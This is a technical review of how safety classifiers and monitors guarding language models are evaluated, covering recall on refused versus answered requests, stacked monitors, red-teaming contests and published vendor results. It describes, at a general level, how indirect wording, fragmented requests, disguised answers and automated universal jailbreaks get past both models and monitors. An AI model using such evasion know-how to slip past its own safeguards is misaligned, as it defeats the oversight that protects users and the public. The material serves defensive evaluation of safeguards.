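The recall of a classifier that checks requests counts every harmful request it flags, including those the model would have refused anyway. Suppose users send 100 harmful requests to a model that refuses 90 and gives harmful answers to the other 10. A classifier that flags 88 of the refused requests and 2 of the answered ones has a recall of 90%, but it prevents only 2 harmful answers. A classifier that flagged 20 of the refused requests and 8 of the answered ones would prevent four times as many harmful answers, even though its recall would be only 28%.

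If *a* is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, then

recall = (1 − a) × (recall on refused requests) + a × (recall on answered requests)

harm that remains = a × (1 − recall on answered requests)

In the example, *a* is 0.1 and recall on answered requests is 0.2, so 8 harmful answers per 100 requests remain. Recall on refused requests doesn't affect the remaining harm, but it largely determines overall recall when the model refuses most requests. When *a* is 0.1, a classifier with 90% overall recall could prevent all of the harmful answers or none of them.

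### Softer wording gets past the model and the monitor

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured recall separately on refused and answered requests. It used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three versions. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version spells it out. Language models wrote the missing versions and checked that all three asked for the same thing.

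Karne drew eight responses to each version of each request from Google's Gemma 4 31B model and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave the requested help. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders who judged the answers against the original request agreed that at least one was harmful.

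Karne then tested seven monitors on the requests, setting each one's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. Four are guard models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy. The other three use Gemma's hidden states. Unlike the linear probe, the attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The table's last column counts how many of the 344 requests had a version that the model answered and the monitor missed. The other columns cover the indirect requests.

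| Monitor | AUROC | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Ratio | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
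| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4, so overall recall can be misleading. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests, but the model would have refused all but about 6 of these anyway. It flagged only 15% of the indirect requests, yet this prevented more answers, about 14. It missed another 326 indirect requests that the model would have answered.

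The ratio is less useful to an operator than recall on answered requests. Raising WildGuard's false-positive rate from 1% to 10% reduced its ratio only from 1.4 to 1.1, but the number of requests it missed fell from 177 to 39. Karne correctly concludes that a looser threshold doesn't close the gap between refused and answered requests, but loosening it can still prevent a lot of harm if the operator can accept the false alarms.

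The guards might have higher recall on the refused requests in the table because the model answered the milder ones. To check this, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four guard models' pooled recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9. This makes severity a less likely explanation, although requests within a category can still differ in severity. When the protected model was Qwen3-32B, the guards' ratios of recall on refused requests to recall on answered ones ranged from 1.0 to 3.4.

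There is less evidence about the most dangerous requests. The model that wrote the different versions refused to work on 29 requests, mostly biological ones, so Karne left them out.

An experiment on Qwen3Guard suggests why monitors miss the requests that models answer. Karne calculated the average difference in the guard's hidden states between indirect and blunt versions of the same requests. Adding this difference to the hidden states as the guard processed other indirect requests raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. Adding a random change of the same size had no effect. A difference calculated from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the guard seems to treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm. The protected model appears to do the same, which would explain why both let the same requests through.

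### Stacking monitors and retraining them

Operators often combine monitors so that one can catch what another misses, but if either monitor can block a request, their false alarms also add up. With each monitor set to a 1% false-positive rate, the best pair in Karne's study, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, while the best single monitor missed 153. But the pair's combined false-positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

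Karne had to raise both monitors' thresholds to keep the pair's false-positive rate at 1%, and the pair then missed 163 requests. It would still have missed about 149 if the two monitors' errors had been unrelated, so the overlap in their errors explains only part of the disappointing result. The higher thresholds removed most of the potential benefit because they made each monitor flag fewer requests.

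Averaging the two monitors' rankings reduced the misses to 133, but this was the only one of the 21 pairs where averaging beat the best single monitor. (Anthropic's production system, covered in the next section, also combines the scores of a probe and a separate classifier.) Stacking all seven monitors at a combined false-positive rate of 1% missed 184.

Retraining helped much more. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on versions of 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The table gives recall on the 105 indirect test requests that the model answered, false-positive rates on two kinds of harmless prompt, and average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

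| Training data | Recall, answered requests | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, alarming words | Recall, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three versions | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
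| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When only the harmful training requests came in three versions, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding three versions of harmless requests mostly fixed this but reduced recall somewhat. The retrained guard still flagged 9.4% of harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, compared with 0.4% for the original.

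An operator could raise the original guard's recall by lowering its threshold, but the retrained guard's advantage did not come only from flagging more. At a threshold that flagged 11.2% of the XSTest prompts, the original guard caught 68% of the answered requests, while the retrained guard caught 89% and flagged fewer of those prompts. The gain from 44% to 55% on the other sets is probably a better guide to performance on new attacks, because the same language model wrote the training and test versions of Karne's requests.

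Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to a guard's training data can make the guard worse. When Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on answered requests fell to 4%. Many of the added prompts were indirectly worded, and the guard seems to have learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

### The model's refusals as a classifier to beat

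Another test treats the model's refusals as a classifier and checks whether a monitor catches more harm with the same number of false alarms. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra and colleagues ran this test with 38 "readers" on 15 models. Readers are classifiers that score a request from the model's hidden states. Half of them use the last token of the request, and half use the last token before the reply.

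The test set has 1,712 harmful requests, worded to look more innocent, and 536 harmless ones, worded to look more alarming. The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every classifier's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused. The table gives medians across the models and includes several classifiers that see only the text.

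| Classifier | Training examples per class | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 100 | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 2,000 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 2,000 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 100 | 0.78 | 44% |
| Word-count classifier | 2,000 | 0.75 | 24% |
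| Sentence-embedding classifier | 2,000 | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Used as released | 0.81 | 40% |

The word-count classifier uses only the words and word pairs in a request, giving more weight to rarer ones. It still ranked requests by harm more accurately than the original Latent Guard on all 15 models. It had 20 times as many training examples, but that doesn't explain the difference, because more data barely helped Latent Guard. However, at the models' own false-alarm rates, the two classifiers caught about the same share of harmful requests.

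Latent Guard did much better when it used the hidden state just before the reply. It caught a median of 44% of harmful requests across models, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals. The difference between these medians overstates the typical improvement, because the median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points. Latent Guard beat the refusals on 12 models and did clearly worse on none.

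To find out where this gain comes from, the paper splits it into two parts:

gain = (1 − π) × h_ans − π × (1 − h_ref)

The model refused a share π of harmful requests (median 0.32). The monitor flagged a share h_ans of the requests the model answered (median 0.18) and a share h_ref of those the model refused (median 0.94). Per 100 harmful requests, the monitor therefore caught about 12 that the model answered and missed about 2 that the model refused.

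Most of those 12 catches may not have prevented any harm. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one of a list of stock phrases, so the "answers" included refusals worded differently and harmless partial replies. An audit of 135 such answers to harmful requests found harmful help in 13. If the flagged answers were similar, the 12 catches would have prevented about one harmful answer. That estimate could be too low because the audit wasn't limited to answers the monitor flagged. In a small sample of flagged replies, three or four of the twelve openings seemed to comply fully.

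Mishra and colleagues also asked whether each reader was judging the request or predicting the model's refusal. Their test uses requests on which two models, A and B, disagree, so that one refuses and the other answers. The AUROC of A's score for predicting A's refusals on those requests is π_AB, and the equivalent for B is π_BA. The statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both models' scores depend only on the request, the scores rank the requests identically. A score that predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 then predicts B's with an AUROC of 0.3, which makes Π zero. A positive Π means that each score follows its own model's behaviour.

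Every reader with Π of at least 0.25 beat the model's own refusals, by a median of 4 to 10 percentage points. No reader with Π of 0.18 or less had a median gain above 3 points, and no reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. The readers that improved on the model's refusals were the ones that tracked its decision to refuse. They could catch cases where the model nearly refused, but they are poorly suited to catching requests that the model has no tendency to refuse.

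The one exception came when the researchers set thresholds using only harmless requests with alarming words. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught about 50 percentage points more harmful requests than the refusals did, without closely following the model's decision. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the end of the request also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only 4% of them.

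### Does reading the answer solve the problem?

Karne tested classifiers that score requests, as did Mishra and colleagues. A classifier that reads the response avoids part of the problem if the test labels describe the responses. A refusal then counts as harmless, so flagging it is a false positive and doesn't raise the classifier's recall.

The classifier could still fail on the same requests as the model. An indirect request may produce an indirectly worded answer, which a classifier that relies on blunt wording could miss. Neither study tested this. But a response classifier has more evidence to use than the request alone, because a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some form.

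One way to measure how much harm a classifier prevents beyond the model's own refusals is to calculate its detection rate only among responses that a judge has labelled harmful. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) used this measure for a linear probe that reads hidden states during the first few tokens of the response. Suppose 40 attacks produce 10 harmful responses, and a probe flags 32 of the 40 responses but only 4 of the harmful ones. Its detection rate would be 80% overall but 40% among harmful responses, so the overall rate would overstate how much harm the probe could prevent.

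The study can't show how well such a probe works. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's empirical results, including those for the probe, unsupported. Mitra still stands by the theoretical argument that a defence will miss any attack whose hidden states look harmless to it. This is almost true by definition, and it also applies to a probe that reads the response if an attacker can make the hidden states during the response look harmless.

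*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question chosen by the developer, as a filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without a filter, this small model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful requests. In one version of the system, Jev blocked requests that scored at least 0.9 and allowed those below 0.3. For scores in between, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote an answer and Jev reviewed it without seeing the request.

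The system reviewed an answer only if the model hadn't refused, so every block added to the model's own refusals. The review reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 6.5% to 5.6%. It also raised the share of 250 harmless XSTest requests that went unanswered from 1.6% to 4.0%.

Jev reviewed 36 answers to harmful requests and blocked 7, and it reviewed 43 answers to harmless requests and blocked 6. A co-author read the 13 blocked answers and judged 7 to be harmful and 6 safe. Another 40 answers to harmful requests reached the user, including 29 that Jev had reviewed and passed. Some of these 40 were probably harmless, because the study counted any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer. In a sample of 40 answers that the unfiltered model gave to harmful requests, 34 were harmful.

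This is a disappointing result for reviewing answers, but it comes from one weak model and a reviewer that was not shown the request. The review also covered only cases that were difficult for the request check. Reviewing every answer could have prevented more harm, including some from the 11 answers that reached the user unreviewed.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often existing guards flag a jailbreak when they check only the prompt and when they also check the response. On the ChatGLM3-6B model, checking both raised the rate from 67.6% to 72.0% for Llama Guard 4 and from 39.5% to 39.6% for OpenAI's moderation service. An effective response check could still produce increases this small, because there is nothing harmful to flag when the model refuses a jailbreak that the prompt check missed.

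The figures may also include noise from separate runs. With GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama Guard 4's detection rate fell from 69.4% to 69.1% when it checked both texts. Chang and colleagues count a jailbreak as detected if either check flags it, so adding a check to the same run could not have lowered the rate.

### Tests of the whole system

The most direct way to measure what a classifier adds to a model's own refusals is to attack the model with and without the classifier and compare how often the attacks succeed, as Wang and colleagues did with Llama Guard. Blocking a request that the model would have refused doesn't change the attack success rate.

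Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards in this way on Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. They tried 100 harmful requests in plain form, then ran an automated search three times per safeguard for wording that would get past both the model and the safeguard. The table omits a check for unusual tokens, which blocked nothing.

| Safeguard | Plain requests blocked | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, after search |
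|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% | 74% |
| Guard model (8B) | 98% | 0% | 3% |
| Linear probe, middle layer | 89% | 3% | 73% |
| Linear probe, early layer | 21% | 3% | 75% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 7% | 72% |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | – | 3% | 75% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | – | 3% | 65% |

The two probes show how counting blocked requests can overstate the harm a classifier prevents. On plain requests, the middle-layer probe blocked about four times as many as the early-layer probe, but attack success was 3% with either one. Without a safeguard, only about 7 of the 100 requests got a harmful answer, so most of the middle-layer probe's 89 blocks prevented no harm. With only 100 requests, a difference of one or two harmful answers could be due to chance.

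After the search, neither probe blocked anything, while the guard model reduced attack success from 74% to 3%. The guard checked both the prompt and the response, and the results don't show how much each check contributed. The guard's effectiveness also depends on the attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed instead used a language model to rewrite the prompts, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, 19% of attacks got past the guard.

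A guard can prevent fewer harmful answers when the model itself refuses more of the harmful requests. On Llama 2 7B with no safeguard, the original search succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so even a perfect guard could have prevented at most about 15 harmful answers.

Measuring attack success also requires a grader to judge the responses, and the grader may refuse. In this study, the grader was a language model, and it declined to judge 240 of the 8,003 responses. Counting those 240 as failed attacks would understate attack success, because the grader had often refused precisely when the attack had worked: a second model judged 167 of them to be harmful.

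Counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate with no safeguard from 74% to 66%. The rate with the guard model would have stayed at 3%, because the guard blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader. The guard's apparent benefit would have shrunk from 71 to 63 percentage points. Comparisons between weaker safeguards are more vulnerable to such errors, because many of those safeguards differ by only a few points.

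Alotaibi and Ahmed also had one person label 618 responses, mostly ones the grader had found difficult. The person judged 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels raised measured attack success by at most 6 percentage points for any safeguard, far too little to explain the guard model's advantage.

### When safeguards miss the same attacks

The benefit of combining safeguards depends on how far their misses overlap. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

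p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each safeguard lets through 20%. Together they let through 4% if their misses are unrelated, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 20% if they always miss the same attacks.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, the requests that succeeded against one often succeeded against another. Excluding the guard model, the correlation between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is mostly because some requests are easier to get the model to answer, rather than because the safeguards share a weakness. Two separate runs of the attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. After accounting for how easy each request was, the average correlation between the pairs of safeguards fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

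These correlations were calculated across requests, and the search could word the same request differently against each safeguard. The formula requires both safeguards to receive the same prompt, so the researchers also ran every safeguard on a shared set of 800 prompts. The misses of the early-layer probe and the filter for improbable text had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. A correlation like this results from thresholds that are too high for the attack and is little evidence that the two methods have similar weaknesses. Including a version with no safeguard in the comparison makes such cases easy to spot.

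The six safeguards other than the guard model let through 57% of attacks when combined. Only 47% of the requests had succeeded against all six individually, so testing each safeguard separately would have made the combination look safer than it was.

Adding the guard model to the other safeguards brought attack success down to 2%, compared with 3% for the guard alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect on harmless requests was much clearer, with the guard alone leaving 26 of 100 unanswered and the full stack leaving 83. The stack failed to answer 23 requests that were answered when each safeguard was tested separately, because some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates its reply. The full stack answered two of 400 OR-Bench requests, which are harmless but designed to sound dangerous.

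## Red teaming and production traffic

A fixed test set contains only attacks that somebody has already written. A real attacker who sees an attempt fail will change it, and a small change may get past a classifier that scored very well on the fixed set. This happened to the middle-layer probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment.

Fixed prompt sets also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for prompts that automated attackers wrote to get past earlier OpenAI models. With the production classifiers off, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Astra is probably more robust, since half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. But the attackers had practised on older models, so the result is weak evidence of how well Astra would resist an attacker who practises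 on it.

In red teaming, a company invites people to attack its system, and they can adapt to its defences. But the results depend on who took part and how long they tried. Production traffic, the requests real users send, shows how often a classifier interrupts ordinary work. It can't be used to measure recall, because nobody has labelled the harmful responses among millions of harmless ones.

### Four systems under attack

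Anthropic has published the most detailed results from both red teaming and production traffic. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma et al., 2025) cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest, participants found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous subject. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

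In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared a rebuilt version of that system with three successors. All four guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Classifiers | Protected model |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | A prompt classifier (Haiku 3.5) and a smaller classifier that sees only the output | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Exchange classifier | One exchange classifier (Haiku 3.5) | Claude Opus 4 |
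| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier screens everything, and a larger one (Haiku 4.5) judges what it flags | Claude Opus 4 |
| Production grade | A linear probe screens everything, and the probe and a Haiku 4.5 classifier together judge what it flags | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Attackers got access to the protected model and eight target questions. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. The researchers graded responses with the rubrics described earlier, which language models wrote from an unguarded model's answers. A response passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model.

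An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five of the eight questions. An attack that gets excellent answers to five questions and fails on the rest therefore doesn't count, although those five answers could be dangerous.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
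| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last two systems differ in cost because of their first stages. In the cascade, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and runs on all the traffic, while the second runs on about 10% of it. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second classifier on everything. In the production-grade system, the probe costs almost nothing and the second stage runs on about 5.5% of the traffic, so the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the cascade's cost, as in the table. Anthropic estimates that the production-grade system would add about 1% to the cost of serving Opus 4.

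### Why the prompt should help

The researchers had two reasons to expect an exchange classifier to beat an output-only one. Both came from attacks on the last-generation system.

In the first kind of attack, the user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them across a long text, and asks the model to put them together. A prompt classifier may not recognise the pieces, but once the model starts to reassemble them, an exchange classifier can check the pieces and the result together. In the second kind, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, as with the code words for chemicals mentioned earlier. An output-only classifier doesn't receive the instructions that explain the disguise.

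Disguising a model's answers also makes them less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this kind to Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Since the loss varied so much, they expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Neither attack used code that depended on the prompt, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy would fall with the disguises that are hardest for an output-only classifier to detect.

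The first two systems differ in model size as well as in whether the output classifier sees the prompt. The exchange classifier reads outputs with a Haiku-sized model, while the last-generation system used a smaller one, which is why the exchange classifier uses 50% more compute. A larger output-only classifier might have achieved some of the same improvement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing the prompt. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to run the same Haiku model on outputs with and without their prompts.

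### Is 13 against 2 a real difference?

The vulnerability rate fell by more than half between the first two systems, and Anthropic reports this as a cut of more than half in successful jailbreaking attempts. But the counts are small. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the two systems' 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If both systems were equally hard to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 24.5% chance of being one of the exchange classifier's. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

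P(0) + P(1) + P(2) = 0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³

= 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.25

A split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore happen by chance about one time in four. The same calculation works for the other pairs.

| Comparison | Vulnerabilities | Newer system's share of queries | Probability of a split at least this favourable to it |
|---|---|---|---|
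| Last generation and exchange classifier | 13 and 2 | 24.5% | 0.25 |
| Last generation and two-stage cascade | 13 and 5 | 45.0% | 0.11 |
| Last generation and production grade | 13 and 1 | 22.2% | 0.15 |
| Two-stage cascade and production grade | 5 and 1 | 25.8% | 0.51 |
| Last generation and all three successors | 13 and 8 | 58.8% | 0.045 |

None of the four comparisons between single systems is convincing. The 95% interval for the production-grade system's rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the last-generation rate of 0.0187. The last row better supports the idea that exchange classifiers are harder to beat, because all three successors use them. But grouping the successors after seeing the results makes 0.045 look like stronger evidence than it is.

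All these probabilities are also too optimistic because they treat queries as independent. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and a person who finds one vulnerability may soon find a related one. The queries are closer to a test of a few dozen ideas than to hundreds of thousands of separate attempts, although the paper doesn't give the number of attackers.

The query totals also depend on how strict the classifier is. To leave out people who used the free access for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. A stricter classifier puts more users above that threshold, which raises its query total and lowers its vulnerability rate even if users find just as many vulnerabilities.

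The conditions also changed between systems. The protected model differed, but the researchers argue that this matters little because Sharma and colleagues had found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifier. For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers the old questions with their rubrics, and moved reward money from partial successes to universal ones.

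Some of these changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the later systems' low rates more impressive. But the new rewards could also have lowered the count by discouraging people from submitting attacks that worked on only six or seven questions.

### Discovery times and universal jailbreaks

The time attackers needed is some further evidence that the newer systems are harder to break. Four attacks succeeded on all eight questions against the last-generation system, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. One such attack succeeded against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Contest participants found none that worked against the cascade or the production-grade system.

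These results also rest on small numbers. Per thousand queries, the last-generation system had 0.0058 attacks that passed on all eight questions and the exchange classifier had 0.0044, which is hardly a difference. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 queries would produce about one such attack, so finding none for the production-grade system would be unsurprising even if it were no better. The 100-hour figure is one person's estimate of their own time.

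Red teamers took 30 hours to find the production-grade system's only vulnerability, longer than the fastest discovery in any other system. But the fastest time tends to be shorter when more vulnerabilities are found, so the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if each vulnerability is equally hard to find. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the production-grade system's one.

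Cunningham and colleagues estimate from server logs that people spent a total of 1,736 hours attacking the production-grade system. They report only one vulnerability from that effort, so an amateur working for a few evenings would probably fail to find one.

Contest participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the contest later found some, using considerable effort and automated tools. The production-grade system's clean record comes from about a third as many queries, so it is weak evidence that the system would withstand such experts.

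### What users experienced

The production-grade system refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. It ran as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without affecting what users saw.

Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05% if harmful queries are rare.

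Anthropic also presents the result as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Most of that drop came from the rebuilt last-generation system, which has separate prompt and output classifiers and refused only 0.073% of production queries. The further drop to 0.050% is about a third, and the exchange classifier and the cascade both refused fewer queries than the production-grade system. The traffic also differed between systems, so small differences may reflect what users asked.

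For the first two systems, the researchers had set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Refusal rates in production were lower, at 0.073% and 0.038%. But when Tehabsim and colleagues moved thresholds from a curated set to real users' prompts, false alarms rose. A public calibration set can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a classifier will trigger in production, and researchers can only find out which by measuring live traffic.

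### The probe on stored attacks

Before putting a probe into a live system, Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red teaming. They used only exchanges from people whose attacks had never gone into classifier training, and cut the texts off at 20,000 tokens. An attack counted as successful if graders found the complete response harmful and the classifier never flagged it. This definition could understate the success rate, because an attacker keeps whatever text arrived before the flag.

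With every classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. This probe uses the hidden states of all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and was trained with the modified loss from an earlier section. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade's first stage and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

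A weighted average of the logits from the probe and the Haiku classifier did best:

combined logit = α × probe logit + (1 − α) × classifier logit

Combining the two separate classifiers helped much less than combining the probe with the Haiku classifier. This is probably because the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, so each could catch more of the attacks the other missed. The probe and Haiku combination also worked better than Karne's combinations of open monitors, where averaging rarely beat the best single monitor.

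The researchers chose α for each pair by minimising attack success on the test set, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The bias is probably small for the pair of the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

A more serious concern is that the stored attacks were probably aimed at earlier systems without a probe, so the people who wrote them had no reason to look for wording that would fool one. A probe could do well on these attacks and still fail against attackers who adapt to it, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe did. The live red teaming of the production-grade system is the better test because its attackers faced the probe.

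The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The production-grade system reduces the effect of these false positives by sending flagged exchanges to a second stage instead of refusing them. But the probe still contributes to the final score, which is 0.55 times its logit plus 0.45 times the Haiku classifier's. If the probe gives a chemistry student's question a logit of 4 and the Haiku classifier gives it −4, the score is 0.4. To bring the score below zero when the probe's logit is positive, the Haiku classifier's logit has to be negative and larger in magnitude.

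On the stored exchanges, a cascade of this kind outperformed the Haiku classifier alone with about a hundredth of the compute. The second stage uses almost all of the cascade's compute, so this figure means sending it about 1% of exchanges. In production, the probe sent on 5.5% of exchanges, which takes about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on all of them.

### Recall without false alarms

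Developers also publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In its July 2026 card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports recall for its misuse monitor. The monitor's fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology or cybersecurity. If so, a reasoning model decides whether the content falls in a prohibited category and blocks high-risk responses.

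| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on responses | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI built this test from difficult cases, including borderline ones from real traffic, conversations its investigators picked out, and synthetic examples. Recall on more obvious misuse would probably be higher. But OpenAI gives no false-positive rate alongside these figures, and a monitor that blocked everything would have 100% recall. The figures therefore can't show whether this monitor is better than Anthropic's classifiers.

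Overall recall is higher than recall on either prompts or responses, so a case presumably counts as caught if the monitor flags either one. Both checks miss 5.2% of biology cases and 19.4% of cybersecurity cases. If the checks covered the same cases and their misses were unrelated, those figures would be about 1.3% and 5.1%. The formula from the previous section gives a correlation between misses of about 0.4 for biology and 0.8 for cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the response adds less than one percentage point of recall.

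The public card summarizes an internal safeguards report. OpenAI withholds some details because they could help attackers, as it does for GPT-6 Astra. It also keeps its detailed biological threat scenarios private, although it shares them with selected outside experts. Withholding descriptions of weak points is a reasonable precaution, but it is less clear why a false-positive rate would help an attacker.

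Anthropic's 2026 publications mostly report false alarms relative to earlier versions. In Anthropic's tests, an update announced on August 7 reduced biology-related fallbacks from Fable 5 to a less capable model by about 85%. A better classifier could produce that reduction, but so could a higher threshold that also lets more harmful responses through. Comparing recall before and after the update would distinguish the two.

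For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model is more capable in that area. The company acknowledges that the classifiers will still block some harmless and borderline uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

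### Attacks on OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the disguises that Anthropic tested. With blocking on, the success rate under the jailbreak fell to 10.0%.

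After further changes, the rate for this attack fell to 0%. OpenAI had fixed a known weakness, but this result doesn't measure how well the safeguards would handle a new attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6. Its testers often needed only hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to preserve the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the testers reported, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

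Those hours are not directly comparable with the 30 or 100 hours in Anthropic's contest. Unlike real attackers, the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw its verdicts as they worked. The tests also covered a different subject, and the testers wanted the model to carry out long tasks rather than answer eight questions.

Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to get prohibited help without making the model much less capable. However, OpenAI's own searches found new attacks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them.

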